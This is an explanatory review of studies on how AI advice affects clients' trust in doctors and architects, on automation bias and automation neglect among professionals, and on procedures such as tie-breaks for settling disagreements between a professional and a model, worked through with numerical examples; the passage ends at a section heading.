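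Small differences between the AI and the doctor usually led patients to ask questions, but large ones could do more damage to trust. An AI told one patient that radiating pain could be shingles, but the first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. After the examination found nothing and a second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, the patient trusted the first doctor less. The patient still went to doctors to settle the question.

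Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 adults who had used AI for symptoms and seen a health professional in the previous six months. People who rated the AI's explanations more highly also trusted physicians more. Agreement between the AI and the doctor partly explained this link, as did a better understanding of what the doctor had said. Holding the other factors constant, each additional point for agreement on a five-point scale was associated with 0.15 more points of trust, and each additional point for understanding with 0.20 more.

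The survey is weak evidence that AI use raises trust. Everyone in it used AI, so it can't compare users with nonusers, and the AI's advice and the doctor's visit may have concerned different illnesses. The main ratings all rose and fell together, as they would if some people give high marks to everything. The hospital experiment is better suited to detecting an effect of access, but its evidence about trust comes from a small and uneven patient survey. Both studies could be right if agreement raises trust a little and serious disagreement lowers it. The overall effect would then depend on how often each happens.

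### Professionals who use AI themselves

Clients also judge a professional for consulting a model at all. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) reports a June 2024 survey that described a "Doctor M" of average experience to 1,762 US adults and asked how likely they were to seek the doctor's help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.63 when the description said that Doctor M didn't use AI, 0.50 when it didn't mention AI, 0.34 when it said the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" moderately, and about 0.30 when the use was extensive. Trust fell too, and the pattern held across age, gender, education and political party, though it was weaker among people who often used AI themselves.

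Participants knew almost nothing else about Doctor M, so one sentence about ChatGPT could greatly affect their opinion of the doctor. They also had no information about how well the AI performed, the factor that mattered most to patients in Bracic and colleagues' study. In the lung experiment, participants could read the radiologist's finding, and a radiologist who used an AI that agreed with it fared as well with them as one who used no AI.

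Clients may be objecting to the possibility that the professional has stopped thinking. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested this with members of the public in Germany, who imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the medical decision averaged 5.00 out of 7 when an AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features in the images. In the second, with 570 people, trust was lower with the diagnosing AI only when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together. When the doctor examined the images before checking the AI, trust was about equal for the two kinds of support. The type of support did not clearly affect whether people would follow the advice.

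An architect who uses a cost model could therefore lose less trust if she prices the job first and tells the couple that she did.

A second opinion is harder to handle when it contradicts the professional in front of the client. In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 US adults had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex," a language model playing a doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant that either agreed or disagreed. According to the abstract, disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty, which reduced their trust in the doctor, while agreement made the recommendation more credible but the doctor seem lazier. Penn State's account of the study, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, reports instead that disagreement made the doctor seem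 lazier. The effect on uncertainty is the safer finding because both accounts report it.

Penn State also reports that these effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex humanlike, and that disagreement raised uncertainty more among people who consider machines more accurate and objective than humans. Because the doctor was an AI and the sample was small, the experiment is only a rough guide to how patients would react to their own physician.

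Two of the researchers offer doctors different advice about disclosure. Cheng Chen suggests communicating the disagreement implicitly, for example by saying that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring together. S. Shyam Sundar suggests pointing out the disagreement and explaining it, for example by saying that the AI's data came mostly from white, Western people and may not apply to this patient. The experiment compared agreement with disagreement and didn't test either approach. Chen's wording would probably cause less alarm during the visit, but a patient who later reads in the medical record that the AI disagreed may feel misled. Sundar's approach avoids this problem but works only if the doctor has a real reason to doubt the AI.

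### How an adviser might respond to a rival figure

A professional who expects clients to consult a model can also change her advice in advance. Liu and Sinchaisri work out how an adviser would do this if she wanted the client's final estimate to be as close as possible to a target. They assume that she can predict the AI's figure, which is plausible because an architect can enter the same address into the same model. But she doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

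Suppose that another architect expects a job to cost $450,000, and her client's guess is also $450,000. A model predicts $412,300, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that he will consult it. He considers his guess, her figure and the model's prediction equally reliable, so he averages them, leaving out the model's prediction if he hasn't consulted it.

Let *x* be the amount she adds to her honest figure. Without the model, his final estimate is too high by *x*/2. With the model, which is $37,700 below her figure, it is off by (*x* − 37,700)/3. She wants the smallest expected squared error:

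½ × (*x*/2)² + ½ × ((*x* − 37,700)/3)²

This is smallest when its slope is zero:

*x*/4 + (*x* − 37,700)/9 = 0, so *x* = (4/13) × 37,700 = 11,600

She therefore tells him $461,600, moving away from the model's figure to offset its pull.

| What the architect says | Client's final estimate without the model | Client's final estimate with the model |
|---|---|---|
| $450,000 (honest) | $450,000 | about $437,400 |
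| $461,600 (shifted) | $455,800 | $441,300 |

If the architect shifts her figure, the client's estimate is wrong whether or not he consults the model. Shifting reduces the expected squared error because squaring gives heavy weight to the large miss of about $12,600, but it raises the average miss from about $6,300 to $7,250. An architect who cared about the average miss would do best to give her honest figure, unless she thought the chance of his consulting the model was above 60%.

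The shift grows as consultation becomes more likely. If she were certain that the client would consult the model, she would say $487,700, and the average of the three figures would be exactly $450,000. She shifts most when he gives the model an intermediate amount of weight. If he gives it little weight, she has little to offset, and if he gives it nearly all the weight, changing her own figure achieves almost nothing.

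Her difficulty comes from not knowing whether he will consult the model. In this example, the remaining error is largest when the chance that he will is 60%, and it disappears when she knows whether he will. Patients often leave doctors with this uncertainty. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees hid their AI use, some because they feared the doctor would take it as a sign of distrust.

Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this strategy in their forecasting game. In some rounds, the city system's recommendation missed the true outcome by the same amount as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. Participants' final forecasts were off by 24.9 units on average, compared with 30.3 when the system gave unadjusted advice, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had to know the true outcome to set these recommendations, whereas an architect doesn't know the final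 bill in advance. If the model's estimate is closer to that bill than hers, shifting her figure pulls the client away from the better estimate.

The theory also assumes that clients take the adviser's figure at face value. If architects regularly added $11,600 to offset a model, clients might learn to subtract it, and honest architects would no longer be believed. A client who never consulted a model would get a worse estimate because other clients do. The architect's record would also suffer, since her estimate would be 2.6% too high on a job that cost exactly the $450,000 she expected. And because the adviser chooses the target in the theory, an architect who wanted the client to spend more could use the same calculation to steer him.

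Professionals who want to keep clients happy have the opposite incentive, to move their judgment closer to the AI's. Madanay and her coauthors warn that radiologists may feel pressure to agree with an AI or recommend more testing than it does, which could lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. In Chen and colleagues' hospital experiment, doctors ordered more tests for patients who had access to the chatbot. The researchers think the doctors were mostly accommodating patients' requests, but can't rule out that some ordered tests to protect themselves from complaints.

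Either response is harder to detect when the professional has given an assurance instead of a number. The couple's architect said "within budget," so she has no figure to raise by $11,600, but she can repeat the assurance more firmly than she believes it, or start to hedge once she hears about the model. Neither change would leave a figure that anyone could compare with the final bill.

She could instead keep her honest estimate and try to earn more trust, which Liu and Sinchaisri also analyze. If the client in the example gave the architect's $450,000 figure three times the weight of his own guess or the model's, he would end up at $450,000 without the model and about $442,500 with it. Both are closer to $450,000 than he would get if she shifted her estimate. To earn that trust, she could ask whether he has consulted a model and explain what it left out, such as the damp in a north wall.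 Ding and Wang's interviewees who told their doctors that they had used AI generally reported getting fuller explanations in return.

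## Automation bias in the professional's own judgment

An architect may knowingly adjust her estimate to offset a model's, or to please a client who has seen one, but a model can also shift her judgment without her noticing. Suppose she opens the model's report on a job before pricing it herself. She reads $412,300, walks through the house and settles on $415,000. Her clients see two figures that nearly match and conclude that each confirms the other, though hers may largely repeat the model's. If she had priced the job first, she might have arrived at $450,000, and the gap would have given them a reason to ask questions.

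Researchers have studied this effect mostly in cockpits and hospitals, so their results apply to architects and surveyors only by analogy.

### Errors of commission and omission

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what happens when computers take over monitoring aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka names the two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong instruction, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

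*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) used a simple flight simulator to test whether people miss events that a computer fails to announce and follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the students that the instruments were always right but that the computer was not always right. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

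Students with the computer missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted them, and only one student followed none of them.

The students relied on the computer even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82% when it was about 94%. Excessive trust therefore doesn't explain their reliance. Aviation Today (2000) gives some of Skitka's explanations. People avoid mental effort, they slack off when they share a task, and they tend to treat a computer as an authority.

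The computer still helped on balance. Students who had it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for students without it, because they did better on the 88 events where it worked. By these figures, it raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 points when it failed. At those rates, it would have lowered overall accuracy if it had failed on more than about one event in five.

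Trained pilots made similar errors. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterward, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An architect who tells a client that she checked a model's figure could therefore sincerely believe it and be mistaken.

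### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors have used automated readings for decades, and they sometimes accept incorrect ones. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

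The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the clearest experiment on radiologists, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

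| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those mammograms right. The AI product was fictitious, and its errors came straight after a run of correct suggestions, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be with a tool they knew well.

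Language models give reasons along with their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

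Blinded reviewers scored each physician's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed group may never have seen an error.

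### Whether the machine is to blame

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter or a misprinted textbook will also do worse, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial's design leaves it open to this objection. Its registration, in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists only two groups, one given sound ChatGPT advice and the other flawed ChatGPT advice. No group received the same errors from a human colleague, so the trial can't show that physicians are more likely to accept errors from a machine than from a person. No group worked unaided either, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of any help from good advice.

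*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

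The objection is weaker for errors of omission. When the flight computer gave no alert, it gave the students no false information, but they still missed 41% of the events. Because the computer was monitoring the gauges, they had stopped watching them closely. A misprinted textbook doesn't have that effect, but a defect-spotting program that a surveyor uses on every house might. Qazi and colleagues planted errors only in advice, so their trial doesn't measure this effect.

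A client needs to know how often a professional would catch a model's mistakes. Whether she would have believed a human colleague's mistake just as readily may not matter much to the client. A model's mistakes also reach more people than a colleague's, which mislead only one office. If a cost model misjudges old wiring, it misleads every office that uses it, so a client who asks a second architect may hear the same error again.

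### When the results contradict the model

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors correct for a bad model once they see how its predictions turn out. They asked doctors to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, chose whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

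In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the right answer.

| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label | Right answer |
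|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients, despite seeing evidence against them. In the second experiment, the average doctor left about 19 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as among treated patients. The doctors may have overlooked this because they considered how many patients recovered on the drug, but not how many would have recovered without it. That would fit their ratings for patients labeled high-sensitivity, which were close to 70 in both experiments, the recovery rate among treated patients.

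The labels also affected what evidence the doctors collected. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the high-sensitivity patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. Similarly, a surveyor might open up walls only where software predicts damp, find some there, and conclude that the software works without learning how much damp he would have found elsewhere.

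Vinas and colleagues gave the doctors almost no information beyond the label and the outcome, whereas a doctor in practice would know the patient's history. They also didn't warn the doctors that the classification might be untested, so the doctors may reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked it. The experiment doesn't show that attributing the labels to an AI mattered. An earlier study by the same group used a similar procedure with members of the public, without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI, and found the same pattern. The doctors' attitudes toward AI also had no significant effect on how they treated patients. These results are consistent with Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that people defer to an official-looking classification wherever it comes from.

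### Training, partners and traffic lights

Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch a model's errors. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Researchers have tried several ways to improve human review.

Participants whom Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught about automation bias made fewer errors of commission but just as many of omission. This makes sense, since people can learn to question an instruction, but when a system misses a problem, there is no instruction to question. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial still made errors after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether training reduced them. In DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Vinas recommends training in critical thinking, which has reduced people's tendency to see causes that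 aren't there.

In the flight experiments, crews of two missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Having two architects review the same model report together may therefore be no safer than having one review it. Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots feel accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more often and make fewer errors, though this may be because conscientious people tend both to feel accountable and to double-check.

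A more recent idea is to show professionals how far to trust each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a green, amber or red light rating each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

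The gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, but the two trials used different models and the new one had no group with error-free advice, so it is unknown how much of the loss the cues reversed. The design also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light.

The light probably works better on planted errors than it would on natural ones. The researchers put the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice, so the three other models had no particular reason to make them too and could flag them. But models trained on similar text may make the same natural error, and then the light would be green. A physician who has come to rely on the light would be less likely to check the advice than one who never had it.

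Explanations are another option, but the evidence on them is mixed. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, written explanations made lay people more likely to follow a wrong AI. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working unaided. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation and 2.5 points higher with a ranked list of possible diagnoses, but both gains could be due to chance.

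Reasoning may have helped radiologists and not the public because radiologists know enough to spot a bad step. Better advice could also account for some of the 7.2-point gap between the radiologists who saw the reasoning and those who saw only an answer. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single answer.

### Giving a good model too little weight

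Making professionals warier of a model could backfire if they are already too wary of it, as radiologists seem to have been in an experiment on chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed 227 professional radiologists X-rays with or without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

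The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. The ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have scored 0.88. Yet radiologists who saw the predictions were no more accurate on average than those who did not. Their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but losses in some cases canceled the gains in others. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident that the condition was absent.

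To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combine the two sources. Their model uses odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds before)

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combines the sources correctly has a *b* and *d* of 1 and counts only what the AI adds to her own knowledge. The radiologists had a *d* of 0.88, close to 1, but a *b* of only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this low weight *automation neglect*. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were entirely separate from their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

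Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has it. The AI's prediction is also 30%. If both estimates are based on the same shadow in the image, the AI's prediction adds no new information, and she should stay at 30%.

If the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence, she will think it raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Giving that factor full weight would raise her own estimate from 30% to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it rises to about 40%. That is still too high, but less so than with full weight, because giving the AI too little weight offsets part of the double counting. The radiologists in the study tended to raise their probabilities when they saw AI predictions between 20% and 60%.

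*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that showing people an informative AI prediction can make their decisions strictly worse if they misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), also theoretical, similarly shows that AI assistance can improve or impair a worker's decisions, depending on the AI's ability and the size of the overlap.

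The estimate of 0.26 is an average and may not apply in other settings. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 members of the public judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then see an AI's verdict and revise. Participants barely changed their judgments when the verdict confirmed a strong opinion and changed them most when it contradicted one. Two other models of how people revise their beliefs fitted their answers better than the kind Agarwal and colleagues used. But the AI gave a verdict without a probability, and the participants weren't experts.

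Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar lack of benefit outside radiology. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than they did.

The format of the advice may partly explain why some radiologists copy a wrong rating while others neglect a good prediction. The mammogram readers saw a category that they could adopt as it stood, from a product that had just been right ten times in a row. The chest radiologists saw a probability and had to decide how much to change their own estimates. The same radiologist can also make both errors. If she gives a model the same modest weight in every case, she will rely on it too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. To avoid this, she would need to know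 in which cases the model is right, and she can't learn that from the average effect of AI on her accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better.

### Two opinions that fail together

The experiments mostly measure the professional's accuracy, but a client who consults both a professional and a model also cares whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose an architect and a model each predict correctly 80% of the time whether a renovation will stay within budget. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 20% × 20% = 4% of cases.

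Now suppose the architect reads the model's answer first. In 16% of cases, the model is wrong and she would have caught the error on her own. If she adopts half of those errors, she and the model are both wrong in 4% + 8% = 12% of cases. She might also adopt half of the model's right answers where she would have been wrong, which is the benefit people hope for. The table shows both possibilities.

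| Out of 100 cases | She judges independently | She adopts half of the model errors she would have caught | She also adopts half of the right answers she would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 | 72 |
| Only the architect right | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Only the model right | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Client sees agreement | 68 | 76 | 84 |
| Architect right | 80 | 72 | 80 |
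| Agreed answer is right | 94% | 84% | 86% |

When the architect adopts only the model's errors, the client sees the two agree more often, in 76 cases instead of 68. But about one in six of those agreed answers is wrong, up from about one in 17. Disagreement is the client's only warning that the model might be wrong, and the architect now disagrees with only 8 of the model's 20 errors, down from 16. Even someone who settled every disagreement correctly could get only 88 cases right, down from 96.

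Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because the architect and the model may both miss the same rot behind plaster. If she would have been wrong in half of the 20% of cases that the model gets wrong, both are wrong in 10% of cases before she opens the report. If she then adopts half of the remaining model errors, the figure rises to 15%.

The last column shows the bias that is hardest to detect. The architect gains as much from the model's right answers as she loses from its errors, so she is still right 80% of the time, and anyone who audits her record will find no sign of bias. But she and the model are both wrong three times as often as when she judged independently, and the couple see them disagree half as often. She could avoid this by writing down her own answer before she opens the model's report, though she has a reason not to if she expects blame for contradicting a model that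 turns out to be right.

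## Procedures for settling a disagreement and how accurate each one is

A professional who writes down her answer before opening the model's report keeps any disagreement visible, but someone still has to settle it. She can do so herself after reading the prediction, which takes a few minutes and depends on her ability to tell good advice from bad. Her office can let the model's answer stand, which takes almost no extra work per case but requires evidence that the model is more accurate than she is on similar cases. If her answer is a figure, anyone can average it with the model's. The office can also pay a second professional to break the tie or convene a panel, if it can find qualified people who haven't yet taken a side.

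Disagreements about a quantity, such as the cost of a renovation, are easier to settle than disagreements about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a roof needs replacing or a scan shows cancer.

### Leaving the decision to the professional

Most systems that pair a professional with a predictive model leave the decision to the professional. But people often misjudge a model's advice, and their current trust in the model affects which advice they accept. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 written cases. For each case, they chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

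Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Their trust was based on earlier cases, so it was a poor guide to whether the AI was right about the next patient.

The researchers then adjusted the advice to the user's trust, showing arguments for the AI's suggestion when trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. In experiments with doctors and with lay people answering science questions, this reduced misplaced reliance by up to 38%, though each version of the medical experiment had only 20 doctors. The method also requires a measure of how much the user trusts the AI. Participants reported their trust after every case, which busy professionals are unlikely to do, and the researchers could not infer it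 accurately from behavior.

### A second professional breaks the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the adviser procedure with one in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case.

The researchers tested the tie-break on ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets concerned medical diagnosis (skin cancer and growths in the colon), three online reviews, two misinformation and one whether offenders would be arrested again. Several people had judged each case without help, so the researchers could combine any two of their judgments with the AI's answer and calculate the tie-break's result. They then compared its accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

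The tie-break was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain ranged from 0.2 points for judging beer reviews, effectively no difference, to 6.6 for spotting fake hotel reviews. In four datasets, some people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. The tie-break was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three.

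The gain came from how each procedure handled disagreements.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their own answers. They resisted wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. Since the AI was right in most disagreements, keeping their own answers caused more errors than it prevented. Many had already committed to an answer, which may explain why they resisted wrong advice far more than the mammogram readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who copied wrong ratings.

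### The two formulas

Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. Berger and colleagues give the accuracy of the tie-break as:

tie-break accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The terms cover the three ways to reach a right answer: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, or only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees.

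For the adviser procedure, let *t* be the share of correct opposing advice that people take and *f* the share of wrong opposing advice that they follow:

adviser accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *t*

Suppose surveyors judge correctly 70% of the time whether a roof needs replacing, and a program does so 80% of the time. The measured rates give *t* = 0.34 and *f* = 0.20.

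tie-break: 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826

adviser: 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 0.754

Out of 100 roofs, the surveyor and the program disagree on 38 (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%). The program is right on 24 of these and the surveyor on 14. The tie-breaker is right on about 27, while a surveyor who sees the program's advice is right on only 19.

The same arithmetic gives the accuracy of the other procedures and the labor each one requires. In the three-surveyor vote, the third surveyor inspects the roof only if the first two disagree. In the panel, three new surveyors vote on every roof where the first surveyor and the program disagree.

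| Procedure | Right answers per 100 roofs | Surveyors needed per roof |
|---|---|---|
| One surveyor alone | 70 | 1 |
| Surveyor decides after seeing the program's answer | 75 | 1 |
| Three surveyors vote without the program | 78 | 2.42 |
| The program's answer stands | 80 | 0 |
| Second surveyor breaks the tie | 83 | 1.38 |
| Panel of three settles each disagreement | 86 | 2.14 |

If an inspection costs $500, the tie-break adds an average of $190 per roof to the cost of the adviser procedure and gives about seven more right answers per 100 roofs. Each extra right answer therefore costs about $2,600, which is probably much less than the cost of replacing a sound roof. The panel costs another $380 per roof and gives three more right answers per 100 roofs, at about $12,000 for each extra right answer.

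The ranking depends on how accurate the program and the surveyors are. If the program were less accurate than the surveyors, the three-surveyor vote would beat the tie-break. If the program were right more than about 84% of the time, it would be more accurate alone than with the tie-break, because a tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time would overrule it too often when it was right.

### When the tie-break loses

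The table assumes independence, meaning that one judge being right about a roof doesn't change the chance that another is. But real cases differ in difficulty, and the surveyors may also be wrong about roofs the program gets wrong. Under independence, a tie-breaker would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers were right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 47% when it was wrong. If we apply those rates to the 38 disputed roofs, the tie-break gets 79.6 of 100 roofs right, slightly fewer than the program alone.

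Berger's group found the same pattern in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), using six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and rearrest. The tie-break beat a three-person vote in every dataset, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone beat the tie-break in all six, so the tie-break's practical advantage is over other procedures in which a person approves every decision.

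Human judges also share errors with one another. In five of the six datasets, people's answers resembled other people's more than they resembled the AI's, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. This helps explain why replacing one human voter with an AI can make a vote more accurate. By the same logic, a second surveyor from the same firm is a weaker tie-breaker than one with different training.

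The procedure fails when people have little skill at the task. People identified fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, barely above chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. With those accuracies, the formula predicts that the tie-break will be right 69% of the time. People who saw the AI's verdict and its accuracy rate did 6 percentage points better than the tie-break, because they could follow the AI.

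The procedure's accuracy also depends on the tie-breaker's skill. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The procedure beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill, when the tie-breaker came from the top third, but did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the bottom third. An office should therefore save its most accurate people for the disputed cases, which are usually a minority. The procedure needed a tie-break in 22% of cases for book reviews, 49% for hotel reviews, and 20% for expert doctors judging growths in the colon.

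The tie-break also needs a reasonably accurate AI. It scored 10.4 points higher than the adviser procedure on cases where the AI was right and 11.9 points lower where the AI was wrong. If those effects held for other models, the tie-break would do worse than the adviser procedure with any model that was right less than about 53% of the time.

### Letting the model's answer stand

Hospitals have some evidence on how accurate an AI would be if doctors did not have the final say. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) compared an AI's readings of X-rays from 959 injured patients with those of radiologists who could consult the AI. Per fracture, the AI was 94.1% accurate and the radiologists 93.4%. Per patient, both were 96.5% accurate. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed and missed 37 that they found, but it raised more false alarms.

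These accuracies are probably too high. The AI made 68 errors and the radiologists 76, for a total of 144, which is the number of cases on which they disagreed, so the study recorded no case in which both were wrong. The researchers may have treated every agreed reading as correct, in which case a fracture that both missed would count as a success for both. This would not affect the comparison between them, since counting a shared error would lower both scores equally.

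### Arbitration in breast screening

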